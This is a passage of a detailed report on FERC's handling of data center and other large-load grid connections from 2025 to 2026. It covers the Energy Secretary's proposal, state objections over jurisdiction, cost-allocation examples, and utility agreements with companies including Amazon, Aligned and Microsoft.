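Those regular charges would depend on how much power the site had the right to draw from the grid. Charges for the services that keep the grid stable would depend on the load's full peak demand, even if a power plant next door supplied all its energy. Two months later, FERC divided the charges similarly for co-located data centers in PJM. In both cases, the bill goes to the utility or other eligible customer, not directly to the data center.

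Customers would also be able to build some of the equipment themselves, as power plant developers already can. A customer with its own contractors could do this if the utility's construction schedule was too slow.

### A 500-megawatt load with a 600-megawatt plant

For co-located sites, Wright proposed studying how much power the owner asks to send to or take from the grid, rather than the full size of the load and the plant. The right to send power is called an "injection right", and the right to take it is called a "withdrawal right".

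The notice gives the example of a 500-megawatt load with a 600-megawatt plant. When both run at full power, the plant has 100 megawatts left over, so the owner could ask for 100 megawatts of injection rights and no withdrawal rights. Those rights would not cover the plant's full output if the load stopped, or the load's full demand if the plant stopped.

| Situation | Without limits on the site | With the requested rights |
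|---|---|---|
| Both at full power | 100 MW to the grid | 100 MW to the grid |
| Load stops, plant keeps running | 600 MW to the grid | Plant cuts its output, 100 MW to the grid |
| Plant stops, load keeps running | 500 MW from the grid | Load loses its supply, nothing from the grid |

Engineers size upgrades for the worst flows they expect. Without limits, the grid near this site would need enough capacity to carry away 600 megawatts or deliver 500. With the limits, it only has to carry away 100, which existing lines are much more likely to have room for. The developer could avoid the cost of the upgrades and the years needed to build them.

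This works only if the site stays within its limits. Wright would require "system protection facilities", equipment that prevents the site from sending or taking more power than it has rights to. If the load fell from 500 megawatts to 300, for example, the plant would have to reduce its output to 400. If the plant failed, the equipment would have to keep the load from drawing power from the grid, and the load would need its own backup supply to keep running. An owner who found this too restrictive could apply separately for more rights.

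Wright left open the technical standards, whether to penalize violations, and who should receive any penalty payments. These details mattered because protective equipment had not kept Susquehanna's data center from drawing grid power in 2023, and a failure at the site in Wright's example could add 500 megawatts of unplanned demand.

The proposal treated existing plants more cautiously. The owner would first need a study like those grid operators do for plants proposed for retirement. The study would have to cover conditions at least three years after the proposed change, including expected growth in demand. As in FERC's later order for PJM, the owner would have to pay for any upgrades and wait until they were in service.

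Wright only asked whether the study should also consider if the region would have enough generation left. This may have been the most important question about diverting an existing plant's power in PJM, which was already close to a shortage.

### Reliability, transition and the deadline

Utilities serving large loads would have to meet the mandatory grid reliability standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Wright also wanted NERC to consider whether it needed new standards or new categories of companies that must register with it. Such a change could put obligations on data centers as well as the utilities that serve them.

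The Energy Secretary asked for comments on how to move to the new system, especially for loads already under study. Applying the new rules to those loads could require new deposits and raise costs for developers that had planned around the old rules. Exempting them could encourage a rush of applications before the rule took effect.

The April 30 deadline gave FERC 189 days to settle these issues. FERC typically takes at least a year to develop a major rule, according to Utility Dive, and for this one it would also have had to draft the text. In the notice's final paragraph, Wright wrote that he did not mean to discourage utilities from filing their own changes under section 205. FERC later took the same position in its *Order Regarding Intent to Act* (2026). Utilities and grid operators could therefore propose their own procedures for connecting large loads without waiting for a national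 rule.

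## The objections to the request, and FERC's delay to June

On October 27, 2025, four days after Wright sent his proposal, FERC's *Notice Inviting Comments* (2025) set deadlines of November 14 for public comments on it and November 28 for replies. Industry groups asked for more time, and FERC moved the dates to November 21 and December 5, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOE Large Load Interconnection Proposal Risks Regulatory Collision Course* (2025). Even with the extension, commenters had only 25 days to respond to the proposal's 14 principles and disputed legal theory.

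NARUC, the national association of state utility regulators, counted roughly 175 initial comments in its *Reply Comments of the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners* (2025). Almost all commenters wanted large loads to connect promptly. They disagreed about whether FERC had the authority to set the rules, whether national rules would save any time, who should pay for new lines, and whether data centers willing to cut their power use should be connected first.

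### Can FERC regulate a retail customer's connection?

The fullest legal argument against the proposal, in NARUC's *Initial Comments of the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners* (2025), starts with a 1927 Supreme Court ruling that Rhode Island could not regulate the price a local power plant charged a Massachusetts company. The ruling left a gap that no state could fill, and Congress closed it in 1935 by putting interstate transmission and wholesale sales under a federal agency. In NARUC's view, the states kept everything else, including the connection of retail customers.

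The Federal Power Act limits federal regulation to matters that the states do not regulate, but after *New York v. FERC* that language alone could not settle the dispute. NARUC also needed to show that connecting a data center to a transmission line is not part of transmission, and in its comments it mostly asserted this without arguing for it.

NARUC also argued that FERC had in effect conceded that it lacked this authority by never claiming it. That is weak evidence, because an agency can have a power and choose not to use it.

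The states' practical objection is stronger. A state commission divides a utility's costs among households, shops and factories. If FERC set the terms for one group of retail customers, the commission would have to work within those terms when dividing the remaining costs. The Large Public Power Council, which represents big municipal and other public utilities, warned that FERC could end up controlling the transmission part of retail rates.

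APPA (2025), the broader association of public power utilities, cited section 212(h) of the Federal Power Act, which bars FERC from ordering "retail wheeling", in which a utility has to deliver another supplier's power to a consumer over its own lines. A connection procedure need not violate this ban, because a data center could connect under federal rules and still buy all its power from the local utility.

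NASUCA, the association of state consumer advocates, feared that the proposal would let large loads bypass their local utility in states without retail competition, Utility Dive reported. Wright had written that his proposal would not affect state authority over retail sales. NASUCA replied that nothing in the notice supported that claim.

All nineteen state commissions that filed comments worried about losing authority, according to NARUC. The opposition crossed party lines, with California and New York joined by Louisiana and North Dakota. OPSI (2025), which represents the commissions in PJM's region, shared Wright's goal but defended the states' authority over connections for retail customers. Ohio abstained from that filing. Mark Christie, the former FERC chairman who had voted against the larger Susquehanna arrangement, called the proposal "one of the biggest federal power grabs" he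 had seen in 21 years as a regulator, according to ENR's *Energy Sector Debates New US Rules*.

Some commenters thought FERC had the authority but should use it sparingly. R Street Institute (2025), a think tank that favors competitive electricity markets, did not dispute FERC's power over connections to transmission lines but questioned using it the way Wright proposed. A group of southern environmental organizations suggested that FERC could set a national minimum of protection against cost shifting while the states continued to regulate retail customers.

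### Where transmission ends

NRG Energy, which owns power plants and was redeveloping some of its sites for data centers, strongly supported the proposal. But it thought Wright's way of separating transmission from local distribution would cause years of litigation.

Wright wanted to use FERC's seven-factor test, which considers factors such as how close a line is to retail customers, whether power flows back out of the local system, and whether the line has a reduced voltage. NRG said that some disputes under this test had taken years, that utilities make the first decision for their own reasons, and that no public map shows the results. A developer could buy land beside a high-voltage line without knowing which government's procedure applied.

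NRG proposed that FERC presume any line of 230 kilovolts or more to be transmission unless someone proved otherwise. NRG could find no case in which FERC itself had classified a line above 120 kilovolts as distribution, though FERC had once accepted a state's decision to classify some 161-kilovolt lines that way. The presumption would quickly settle the status of the highest-voltage lines, but a 138-kilovolt line serving a data center would still need the seven-factor test.

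NRG also wanted to remove the 20-megawatt threshold, because it saw no reason to treat a 19-megawatt customer differently from a 20-megawatt one on the same transmission line. Most others wanted a higher threshold. Meta suggested 75 megawatts, and the Edison Electric Institute (EEI), the trade group for investor-owned utilities, wanted 100.

### Building under a rule that a court might strike down

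Even a company that wanted federal rules had reason to worry about a broad rule. Suppose FERC had issued the rule in April 2026 and a developer had used it to connect a 500-megawatt data center in a state without retail competition. The developer would have signed a federal connection agreement and paid $200 million for upgrades, and a court could decide two years later that FERC had no authority over the connection.

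The agreement could then lose its legal basis. The state might require a new application or divide the cost of the upgrades differently, and the utility would not know which customers should pay for the lines it had already built. A court might let existing agreements stand, but neither the developer nor its lenders could count on that when they invested.

If earlier cases are a guide, the uncertainty could last for years. The Supreme Court ruled on Order No. 888 six years after FERC issued it, and an appeals court upheld Order No. 2003 after about four years of dispute. Several data centers could open before the courts finished reviewing a new rule.

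Even Talen, which sells power to data centers, told FERC that the proposal would lead to unnecessary litigation with the states and delay new power plants. However, its new contract with Amazon did not depend on FERC's approval. Chevron wanted standards that did not "stretch jurisdictional boundaries", because a dispute could delay FERC's reforms and lead courts to strike them down.

R Street warned that Wright's deadline gave FERC little time to gather evidence, which would make its decision easier to challenge in court. NARUC asked for a two-day technical conference in January 2026 so that commissioners could question the people proposing alternatives.

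Several of those alternatives avoided the hardest legal question. PJM asked for prompt guidance on matters that FERC clearly regulates, such as transmission planning, cost allocation and the services that keep the grid stable. MISO suggested a policy statement, which would guide utilities without binding them. Georgia's commission and Duke Energy wanted any rule to apply only in regions with a grid operator, which would have exempted most of the Southeast.

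### Would a national process be faster?

The Data Center Coalition repeated its complaint that differing local rules delay investment. SEIA (2025), the solar industry's trade group, also wanted standard procedures and agreements. Microsoft said that access to power was the biggest obstacle to deploying advanced computing in the United States, and that studying data centers and power plants together could speed up connections.

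The big technology companies, however, were divided over federal control. OpenAI wanted a "national interest" designation for loads above 250 megawatts, with a mandatory fast track, according to Latitude Media. Meta preferred guidance and, where appropriate, minimum standards, because detailed rules might slow down utilities that already connected data centers efficiently. The Data Center Coalition urged "a measured approach" that respected the states' role.

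*What's at Stake in FERC's Large Load Proposal?*, an overview from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes developers and technology companies as favoring a stronger federal role. That description fits OpenAI much better than Meta. A company with many connections already under way has more to lose from new rules than one trying to build very large sites quickly.

State regulators replied that they were already acting faster than FERC could. By November 2025, at least 20 states had approved or were considering special terms for large loads. NARUC (2026) sent FERC six examples the following April. In Ohio, the utility AEP's forecast of new demand fell from about 30,000 megawatts to 5,600 under new state terms that discouraged speculative projects.

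The Ohio figures are good evidence that a state can remove doubtful requests. But most of NARUC's examples concern deposits, contract lengths and minimum bills, and the letter gives no waiting times for data centers in any of the six states. The letter is therefore stronger evidence that states can protect other customers than that they connect data centers sooner.

NARUC had a stronger argument when it criticized FERC's own pace. Many state commissions must decide cases by a legal deadline, but FERC has no deadline for cases under section 206. The new services for co-located data centers in PJM may not be available until more than four years after FERC opened its section 206 case on co-location.

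A new federal queue could also become congested. PJM warned that a separate queue for large loads would be hard to administer and might cause more delay. NRG blamed first-come, first-served queues for attracting speculative power plants, and proposed "open seasons" instead. In an open season, the grid operator offers available capacity to all interested customers during a fixed period, so nobody gains by filing early for a doubtful project. Gas pipelines have used this method for decades, and Alberta's grid operator recently used a similar process for data centers.

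American Transmission Company told FERC that the federal requirement for competitive bidding on transmission projects adds 18 to 24 months to construction. The company would benefit from facing fewer competitors, so its estimate should be treated with some caution. By contrast, the Electric Power Supply Association (EPSA), which represents independent power producers, wanted competing transmission companies to be able to take part in connecting large loads.

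Regardless of their views on a national process, EEI, the Data Center Coalition and NRG all wanted FERC to protect arrangements already under way so that developers partway through a state process would not have to start over.

### Paying for the upgrades

Groups that otherwise disagreed with Wright supported his proposal to charge large loads for all the network upgrades they needed. NARUC wanted any rule to include this charge. Joint Consumer Advocates, representing households in Pennsylvania and Delaware, wanted data centers to pay the full cost without later credits. House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2025) wanted the same, and also suggested "take-or-pay" commitments, under which a customer pays for the service it reserved even if it uses less. Sierra Club (2026) collected more than 4,000 comments from members who wanted data center owners, not households, to pay to power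 data centers.

Microsoft was willing to pay up front to get lines built sooner, but wanted its money back over time because other customers would use the lines too. NRG also supported full payment "at least initially". Google accepted long-term contracts with minimum charges as protection in case a data center used less power than it had requested or never opened.

The Steel Manufacturers Association said that data centers might be able to afford full payment but that new electric steel mills almost certainly could not. The objection was awkward because Wright had presented his proposal as help for manufacturing as well as AI. A higher size threshold would not help a large mill, but credits or payment in installments might.

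Utilities opposed direct payment for a different reason. If a data center pays for a line in cash, the utility cannot earn a return on that money. EEI wanted large loads to pay for their use of the whole transmission system instead of for particular upgrades, and utilities to earn a return on everything they built. PJM's transmission owners objected to having to build and operate large parts of the grid without compensation.

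The utilities may be right about the effect on other customers, even though they have a stake in the outcome. If a data center pays only for its own upgrades, it contributes nothing toward the existing grid. In March 2026, WIRES, a transmission industry group, filed a study of the payments a large load would make. The study assumed that FERC prohibits a utility from charging a customer both the shared transmission rate and the cost of that customer's upgrades. Harvard Electricity Law Initiative (2026) replied that WIRES's results depended on this assumption and that FERC had other options, including upfront payment with credits.

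To show why the assumption matters, the table uses the earlier example of a zone with lines that cost $950 million a year and a peak demand of 9,500 megawatts. It gives the change in the other customers' combined yearly payments if a new 500-megawatt data center opens and uses the power it requested.

| What the data center pays | Upgrades cost $30 million a year | Upgrades cost $80 million a year |
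|---|---|---|
| The shared rate, with upgrades included | Others save $19 million | Others pay $28.5 million more |
| Only its own upgrades | No change | No change |
| Its own upgrades plus a share of existing lines | Others save $47.5 million | Others save $47.5 million |

Other customers do better if the data center pays the shared rate when the upgrades it needs are cheap, and pays for the upgrades themselves when they are expensive. Charging it for both helps other customers most, but the data center may reasonably object that it is paying twice for one service, especially if others use the new lines.

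NARUC raised a related problem in its April letter. If a large load paid for upgrades under a federal process and then became exempt from transmission costs in its retail rates, those costs could shift to other customers. Protecting households therefore depends on what a data center keeps paying after it has covered the full cost of its upgrades. The parties were still arguing this in filings in June 2026.

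### Whether flexible data centers should go first

OpenAI supported Wright's idea of faster studies for flexible loads. In its reply, OpenAI (2025) wrote that AI data centers could support the grid in extreme heat or cold if they had generation or could reduce their electricity use, and that it planned to build such flexibility into its own sites "where possible". It did not say how many megawatts it would cut, or for how long.

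Meta opposed limiting the fast track to flexible loads, saying that many data centers can tolerate little downtime and that regulations often restrict the use of backup generators outside emergencies. Meta's statement is some evidence about the industry, since a data center owner would normally benefit from seeming easy to connect.

The most detailed proposal came from consultants working for the developer Eolian Energy. In the *Affidavit of Andrew Levitt, Aniruddh Mohan, Ryan Quint, and Sirisha Tanneeru* (2025), they estimated that a utility could study a data center and a nearby new power plant in 60 to 90 days if the pair could stop exchanging power with the grid whenever its operator asked.

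The local transmission owner would study the plant and the data center together, outside the normal queues. If a line might overload, the owner would first check whether the operator could prevent this by changing the plant's output or cutting the data center's power. If that was not enough, the owner would set a lower limit, possibly zero, on how much power the site could send to or take from the grid. The site could connect immediately within that limit and apply for more through the normal process.

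Most of the time saving comes from skipping the studies of firm service, since the site would not have a guaranteed right to use the grid. The estimate also assumes that the quick study finds nothing that needs detailed analysis. It is a reasoned proposal from experienced engineers and is not based on results from data centers that had already connected this way.

Google supported a similar approach and wanted a 90-day study based on the plant and data center's combined net use of the grid. PJM's transmission owners replied that engineers should study the two separately, in case one kept running without the other. Levitt and colleagues proposed to address this risk by requiring protective equipment that would keep the site within its limits. What happened at Susquehanna in 2023 gives the utilities a reason to test that equipment carefully, but it does not show that every such site needs grid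 capacity for its full demand.

Flexibility can also be expensive for the data center. *How DOE's Proposed Large Load Interconnection Process Could Unlock the Benefits*, a Duke University policy brief by Farmer, Walsh and colleagues (2025), cites one estimate that losing a megawatt-hour could cost an AI data center about $250,000. Another values the lost computing at upward of $750 to $2,000.

A 500-megawatt data center that shut down for 44 hours a year, the amount in the Duke study that Constellation cited, would go without 22,000 megawatt-hours of electricity. At $2,000 per megawatt-hour, the shutdowns would cost $44 million a year, less than the $61 million the data center would pay for capacity at PJM's December 2025 price. At $250,000 per megawatt-hour, they would cost $5.5 billion.

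A developer facing a wait of several years has to weigh reduced computing against no computing at all, because the data center can't run until it has a connection. Farmer and colleagues conclude that most data centers would agree to reduce computing only if that were the sole way to connect promptly. They think a nearby power plant or battery is often more workable, since the computers can keep running while the site draws less from the grid.

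PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, was much more skeptical. In a report published outside the docket, it called voluntary data center flexibility a "regulatory fiction" and estimated what 20 gigawatts of new data centers would cost PJM's other customers. If all of the data centers agreed to cut their power use in emergencies, the cost would be $396 million a year. If 10% refused, it would be $5.48 billion, according to Latitude Media.

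Those 10% amount to 2,000 megawatts, and that much capacity would cost only about $243 million a year at the December auction price. Most of the increase must therefore come from the monitor's assumption that the shortfall would raise capacity prices for everyone. The result shows how costly unreliable promises could be in a market already short of capacity, but not how many data centers would break them.

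Arushi Sharma Frank, an adviser to the flexibility company Emerald AI, agreed with much of the monitor's criticism of PJM's existing programs. PJM cannot send instructions to a particular data center and enforce them in real time. She argued for giving operators that control, which operators in Texas have, instead of dismissing flexibility altogether.

PJM's market monitor wanted data centers to bring their own new generation. In the national proceeding, EPSA argued against making a connection depend on the region's supply of generation, saying that open access did not allow different treatment for new and existing customers. FERC denied the monitor's complaint on the subject on March 23, 2026 (Public Citizen, 2026). NYSRC's *FERC Denies PJM IMM Large Loads Complaint* (2026) explains that the decision was unanimous and rested on the monitor's failure to prove that PJM's tariff was unlawful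 or that PJM was violating it.

### FERC sets its own deadline

FERC changed chairmen during this period. David Rosner was still chairman in mid-September 2025. By April 2026, Laura Swett was chairman, and Rosner remained one of the other four commissioners. None of the public explanations for FERC's timing mentions the change.

On April 16, 2026, two weeks before Wright's April 30 deadline, FERC announced that it would act by the end of June. In the order, FERC said it had reviewed more than 3,500 pages of comments, met with interested parties, and consulted others in the government, but it did not mention the deadline or directly explain why it would miss it. Energy Central (2026) attributed the delay to the volume of comments and the continuing meetings.

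FERC also argued that it had been applying Wright's principles in individual cases. It cited its December order on co-location in PJM, its January approval of SPP's procedures for large loads, and its decisions on several utilities' tariffs and agreements. It had rejected some of those filings, including Tri-State's first proposal, because it exceeded federal authority, and one from Duke Energy Carolinas, because it failed to divide costs reasonably. FERC still concluded that "further action is warranted".

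FERC wrote that in June it would address the problems in a way that was "quick, efficient, and legally durable". NARUC, EEI and Chevron had all asked for a durable result. The shared wording suggests that FERC took the risk of losing in court seriously, though it does not prove that their objections caused the delay.

The Energy Department welcomed the announcement. In the department's *Energy Deputy Secretary Danly Commends FERC Action on Large Load Interconnection Reform* (2026), James Danly, a former FERC chairman, praised Swett's commitment to carrying out Wright's request. He said he expected FERC to act "quickly and decisively" and did not complain about the missed deadline. FERC had asked Rick Perry for more time in 2017, but this time it announced a new date without asking, and the department accepted it.

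FERC had promised only to "act with respect to this docket". It had not said that it would issue a national rule.

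## Agreements that make data centers pay for grid upgrades

While FERC considered Wright's request, several utilities tried to protect their other customers through contracts with data centers. In most of these agreements, the data center guarantees a minimum payment toward the transmission system even if it uses less power than planned or never opens.

### How one data center's upgrades reach other bills

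When a utility builds an upgrade, it adds the upgrade's yearly cost to its "revenue requirement", the total it may collect from transmission customers that year. The yearly cost includes depreciation, taxes, maintenance and a return on the utility's investment. The zone's rate is the revenue requirement divided by peak demand.

Suppose a zone has a revenue requirement of $1 billion and a peak of 10,000 megawatts, so the rate is $100,000 per megawatt. A developer asks for 1,000 megawatts, and the utility builds upgrades that add $60 million a year to the revenue requirement.

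| Demand that arrives | New rate per megawatt | Existing customers' yearly payments |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | About $96,400 | Fall by about $36 million |
| 200 MW | About $103,900 | Rise by about $39 million |
| None | $106,000 | Rise by $60 million |

Existing customers break even if the data center uses 600 megawatts, because 600 megawatts at the old rate brings in $60 million. If it uses less, they pay part of the cost of equipment the utility built for the data center. A contract can prevent this by making the data center pay for at least 600 megawatts, even if it uses less.

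### Why a state's retail tariff may not be enough

States can require minimum payments too. *Commissioner Chang's Concurrence*, a statement on PECO's agreement with Amazon, cites a database showing that more than 60 special tariffs for large loads were in force or under consideration across the country by November 2025. But a state tariff governs what a utility charges its own retail customers, and a transmission zone often includes other utilities.

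If a cooperative with a peak of 500 megawatts shares the zone in the example, and only 200 of the data center's 1,000 megawatts arrive, the cooperative's transmission bill rises by about $2 million a year. The state may have made the data center pay its local utility for the missing 800 megawatts, but the cooperative gets no benefit unless the utility subtracts that money from the zone's revenue requirement, a calculation overseen by FERC rather than the state.

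Buckeye, the Ohio cooperative, and TAPS, a group of utilities that depend on other companies' transmission lines, raised this problem in comments on Wright's proposal. The Kansas commission pointed to a similar gap. FERC noted in its June order to PJM that the state commission's retail plan requires minimum payments from large loads but can't protect Kansas customers from the cost of regional lines planned for data centers that never open.

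### PECO's agreement with Amazon

PECO, the Philadelphia utility owned by Exelon, filed an agreement with FERC on September 23, 2025, for a data center that Amazon planned in Falls Township, Pennsylvania. The agreement set a schedule for the site's growth and required Amazon to provide credit support. Amazon would have to pay the difference if its use brought in less transmission revenue than it had committed to, and a fee if it ended the agreement early. PECO redacted its public application. Utility Dive reported that Monarch Energy Development, a data center developer, thought the guarantee could cost Amazon tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

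Monarch called the guarantee apparently unprecedented, which was an overstatement. FERC had accepted similar agreements from AES Ohio in 2024 and 2025.

PJM's market monitor wanted FERC to reject the agreement until the companies showed that the region had enough generation for the data center. PJM's two previous capacity auctions had produced $30.8 billion in revenue, and the monitor attributed $16.6 billion of it to data centers, including planned ones. FERC approved the agreement in November, saying it dealt only with transmission. Under such contracts, a data center can pay for every line it needs and still raise other customers' bills through the capacity market.

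FERC approved the agreement under the *Mobile-Sierra* doctrine, named after two 1956 Supreme Court cases. Under this doctrine, FERC must presume that a contract is just and reasonable if independent, sophisticated companies negotiated it freely. Anyone who objects has to show that the contract seriously harms the public interest, a much harder test than the usual one. FERC also said the approval set no precedent for other agreements, according to Utility Dive.

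### Commonwealth Edison's guarantee

Commonwealth Edison (ComEd), Exelon's utility in the Chicago area, used the same approach and by January 2026 had signed agreements with eight customers expecting to use more than 6,500 megawatts in total. It said the agreements would keep more than $2 billion in transmission charges off existing customers' bills over ten years, according to T&D World's *ComEd announces new transmission security agreements* (2026).

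One of the agreements was with Aligned Data Centers, which was building a campus in Coal City, Illinois. According to FERC's *Order Accepting Transmission Security Agreement* (2026), Aligned guarantees a minimum payment each year. ComEd calculates the transmission charges on 80% of the demand in Aligned's schedule and multiplies the result by 80%, so the minimum is 64% of the charges on the full scheduled demand. If actual charges fall below the minimum, Aligned owes the difference, up to a cap.

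Aligned must also maintain a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay ComEd if Aligned does not. If the bank declines to renew it, ComEd can draw the full amount and hold the cash. Aligned does not have to top up the letter after ComEd draws on it, so the security can run out. If Aligned ends the agreement early or gives up part of its capacity, it pays a termination fee that depends on the year.

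ComEd promised to credit shortfall payments and termination fees against its transmission revenue requirement. These credits lower the transmission rate for everyone in the zone, including other utilities, which closes the gap in state retail tariffs.

In the invented zone, a 64% guarantee has about the same effect as 640 megawatts of demand. Even if the data center never opened, existing customers would save almost $4 million a year instead of paying $60 million more. But if the upgrades added $90 million a year, existing customers would still pay about $24 million more, because the guarantee depends on the size of the data center and not on the cost of the upgrades.

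FERC unanimously accepted the Aligned agreement on February 17, 2026, again under *Mobile-Sierra*. The commission said the decision did not limit Illinois's power to add protections for retail customers. Utility Dive reported that FERC also approved ComEd's agreements with five other developers, including Equinix and QTS.

### Two filings that FERC rejected

Duke Energy Carolinas tried to charge a customer directly for upgrades. Lockhart Power, an existing transmission customer, wanted service for another 200 megawatts, which required about $40 million of upgrades. Under the proposed agreement, Lockhart would have paid the full capital cost over five years, or $8 million a year before financing costs. It could then have renewed the service without paying more for transmission on those 200 megawatts.

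FERC rejected the agreement in December 2025 because Duke had not adequately supported its figures. According to a statement by Commissioner Judy Chang, FERC also objected to the free renewal, which would have left other customers paying to maintain a grid that Lockhart was still using. Chang suggested charging the ordinary network rate after the first five years.

ComEd's customers help pay for the whole system but might not cover the cost of their own upgrades. Duke had the opposite problem, because Lockhart would have paid for its upgrades and then stopped contributing to the system.

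Tri-State, the western cooperative, wanted protection against generation costs as well as transmission costs. Under its existing rules, customers pay for network upgrades up front but get the money back, and everyone on the system then shares the cost. That works for small, predictable additions. In its *High Impact Load Tariff Filing* (2025), Tri-State said that the ten large requests it had received would more than double its peak demand within ten years, and that such projects were more speculative than ordinary growth.

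Tri-State's proposed tariff would have applied to additions above 45 megawatts. It required an upfront security payment, a minimum contract length, and minimum monthly charges for both peak demand and energy, according to Tri-State (2025). FERC rejected the tariff in October 2025 because it might have regulated retail service. A lawyer at the firm Mintz told Utility Dive that FERC also advised Tri-State to show, if it filed again, that the size of the security payment matched the risk. The version FERC approved in August 2026 kept the 45-megawatt threshold, the security payment and the minimum charges, so FERC evidently did not object to them in principle.

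### Chang's doubts about negotiated agreements

Chang voted for the PECO and ComEd agreements but doubted that they were enough to protect other customers. In the Aligned case, she wrote that FERC had checked only that two sophisticated companies had negotiated the terms freely, not whether the terms were reasonable. In her view, neither company represented the customers who would pay if the guarantee fell short.

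Chang also objected that the payments were not tied to the cost of the upgrades. The Aligned agreement named no specific upgrades, and ComEd promised to support spreading upgrade costs across all its transmission customers. In her example, a 600-megawatt data center guarantees payment for 450 megawatts. If it uses no more than that and needs more than about $200 million of upgrades, other customers' rates go up.

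ComEd answered that its new customers would bring 6,700 megawatts of demand and need only $950 million of upgrades, so rates would fall. Chang replied that the estimate was preliminary, might leave out some yearly costs, and assumed every data center would reach full size.

Chang's numbers partly support ComEd, however. In her example, each guaranteed megawatt can cover about $440,000 of upgrades. If ComEd's customers guaranteed 75% of their 6,700 megawatts, they could cover about $2.2 billion, more than twice ComEd's estimate. At the 64% in the Aligned agreement, they could still cover about $1.9 billion. While they last, the agreements as a group would probably protect other customers, unless ComEd has badly underestimated its costs.

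The bigger weakness of these agreements is their short duration. Chang noted that customers may pay for a transmission line over 40 years, but the agreements run for about eight to ten. If a utility depreciates a $400 million line evenly over 40 years, it still has $300 million to recover after ten. If the data center closes at that point, it has met all its obligations, and other customers pay the rest.

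Chang suggested applying FERC's "higher of" policy, under which a new customer pays either the shared rate or the cost of its own upgrades, whichever is higher. In the hypothetical zone, the shared rate is about $96,400 per megawatt if the whole data center arrives, while the upgrades cost only $60,000 per megawatt, so the data center would pay the shared rate. If the upgrades cost $120 million a year, or $120,000 per megawatt, it would pay for the upgrades instead. Existing customers would be protected in both cases only if the data center arrived, so FERC would still need a guarantee for data centers that didn't.

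Chairman Laura Swett and Commissioner David LaCerte read the policy differently. In a joint statement on the Aligned agreement, they wrote that a utility may charge the higher amount but does not have to. They also argued that *Mobile-Sierra* is only a presumption, and that FERC must step in if a contract seriously harms consumers. This gives consumers some protection, but a modest rise in everyone's rates might never count as serious harm.

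Some utilities were also moving toward charging data centers directly. *FirstEnergy asks FERC to require data centers to pay for transmission interconnection* (Howland, 2026) reported on June 9 that FirstEnergy had proposed doing so with a method borrowed from gas pipelines. On June 18, FERC told PJM to adopt a standard cost recovery agreement or explain why it didn't need one.

### How voluntary are the agreements?

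The *Mobile-Sierra* presumption depends on free negotiation, and a developer that wants to build in ComEd's territory cannot choose another company's lines. A ComEd fact sheet calls a ten-year commitment "a condition of service" for projects above 50 megawatts. ComEd had also asked Illinois regulators to require such an agreement for retail service. Chang wrote that if they approved the request, FERC might have to reconsider whether future agreements deserved the presumption.

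Data center companies also objected to the terms. Monarch feared that PECO's agreement would help ComEd impose a similar one on Monarch's planned Illinois site, which could grow to 1,200 megawatts. It argued that the guarantees might exceed the actual risk to other customers and lead to excessive charges. In the Illinois case, Microsoft complained that ComEd based minimum payments on its expected revenue rather than its actual costs.

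Microsoft and Chang therefore made much the same criticism from opposite sides. A payment based on expected revenue can far exceed what a data center costs the grid when upgrades are cheap, and can leave other customers with part of the bill when upgrades are expensive.

PowerHouse Hillwood's dispute with ComEd shows how much power a utility can have even after both sides sign an agreement. The developer planned a $20 billion, 1,800-megawatt data center in Joliet, Illinois, and FERC had approved its agreement. After a disagreement over when a security deposit was due, ComEd moved to cancel the agreement, along with a retail contract awaiting state approval, Utility Dive reported. PowerHouse Hillwood sued ComEd and asked FERC to reject the cancellation. The developer said the terms of agreements with ComEd's parent company, Exelon, varied from one developer to another. A standard agreement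 would leave less room for this kind of dispute.

### Microsoft's dispute in Wisconsin

In Wisconsin, two utilities negotiated an agreement, without Microsoft, about the company's data center campus in Mount Pleasant. American Transmission Company (ATC) expected to spend more than $500 million connecting the campus to the grid. In the summer of 2026, ATC and the local utility, We Energies, asked FERC to approve a minimum transmission charge based on the campus's projected demand. We Energies would pay ATC for 15 years once the upgrades were finished and pass the cost on to Microsoft, according to Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service.

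Microsoft protested on August 21. It said it was willing to pay for the infrastructure, as it had promised that spring in the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, but that the agreements were full of errors. In its view, they could make large customers pay twice and still let costs reach We Energies' other retail customers. If Microsoft left early, the termination fee could exceed the equipment's remaining value. The utilities could also change some terms without consulting Microsoft, which would have no clear way to question what ATC spent on its behalf.

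Microsoft's complaint about the negotiations is strong, even though the company has an interest in a lower bill. We Energies' parent company is ATC's largest shareholder, so the two utilities were hardly independent, and Microsoft, which would ultimately pay, had no part in the talks. FERC's reason for trusting the PECO and ComEd agreements would be hard to apply here.

The Citizens Utility Board, a Wisconsin consumer group, also protested. It called the plan a likely improvement but argued that a charge based on ATC's standard rates would almost certainly fall short of the cost of serving such large sites. It wanted one method for all the big data centers in ATC's territory. The state commission also considered the agreements an improvement that needed more work. ATC and We Energies maintained that the agreements would protect existing customers.

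A minimum charge that starts when the upgrades are finished also does not cover costs that customers pay before then. ATC was planning more than $2 billion of transmission for data centers across Wisconsin, and under its federal cost-sharing formula it could not charge a data center that was not yet drawing power. State commission staff estimated that We Energies customers would have paid $112 million to $117 million more for transmission by 2028, according to WisBusiness' *Data center critics alarmed by ATC's plans to add $2B+ in transmission*.

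Microsoft asked FERC to appoint a settlement judge to help the parties agree on new terms, or else to reject the plan. Microsoft had pledged to pay, but it could still object to how it was charged. In September 2026, it was keeping open the option to challenge a Virginia order that assigned some transmission costs directly to data centers, according to *Microsoft 'preserving its ability' to challenge data center transmission costs decision* (DiGangi, 2026). It had until November to appeal.

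## The Southwest Power Pool's fast track for large loads

While PJM's members were failing to agree on a plan for large loads, the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) wrote one and won FERC's approval for it. SPP operates in 17 states, from northern Texas to Montana, according to Utility Dive. On January 14, 2026, FERC accepted SPP's study process for large loads and a faster process for power plants that serve them. On June 5, FERC approved a temporary transmission service for large loads that are still waiting for firm supply.

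### Why SPP acted early

SPP expected its peak demand to grow from 56 to 105 gigawatts by 2035, largely because of data centers and industry, according to Energy Central's *Southwest Power Pool approves accelerated large load interconnection policy*. The largest load operating in SPP used only about 200 megawatts. The table, based on SPP's *Submission of Tariff Revisions to Add the High Impact Large Load Processes* (2025), covers requests from loads of 100 megawatts or more.

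| Year | Requested | With a signed agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3,198 MW | 1,498 MW (47%) |
| 2022 | 10,842 MW | 4,600 MW (42%) |
| 2023 | 4,817 MW | 858 MW (18%) |
| 2024 | 6,305 MW | 200 MW (3%) |

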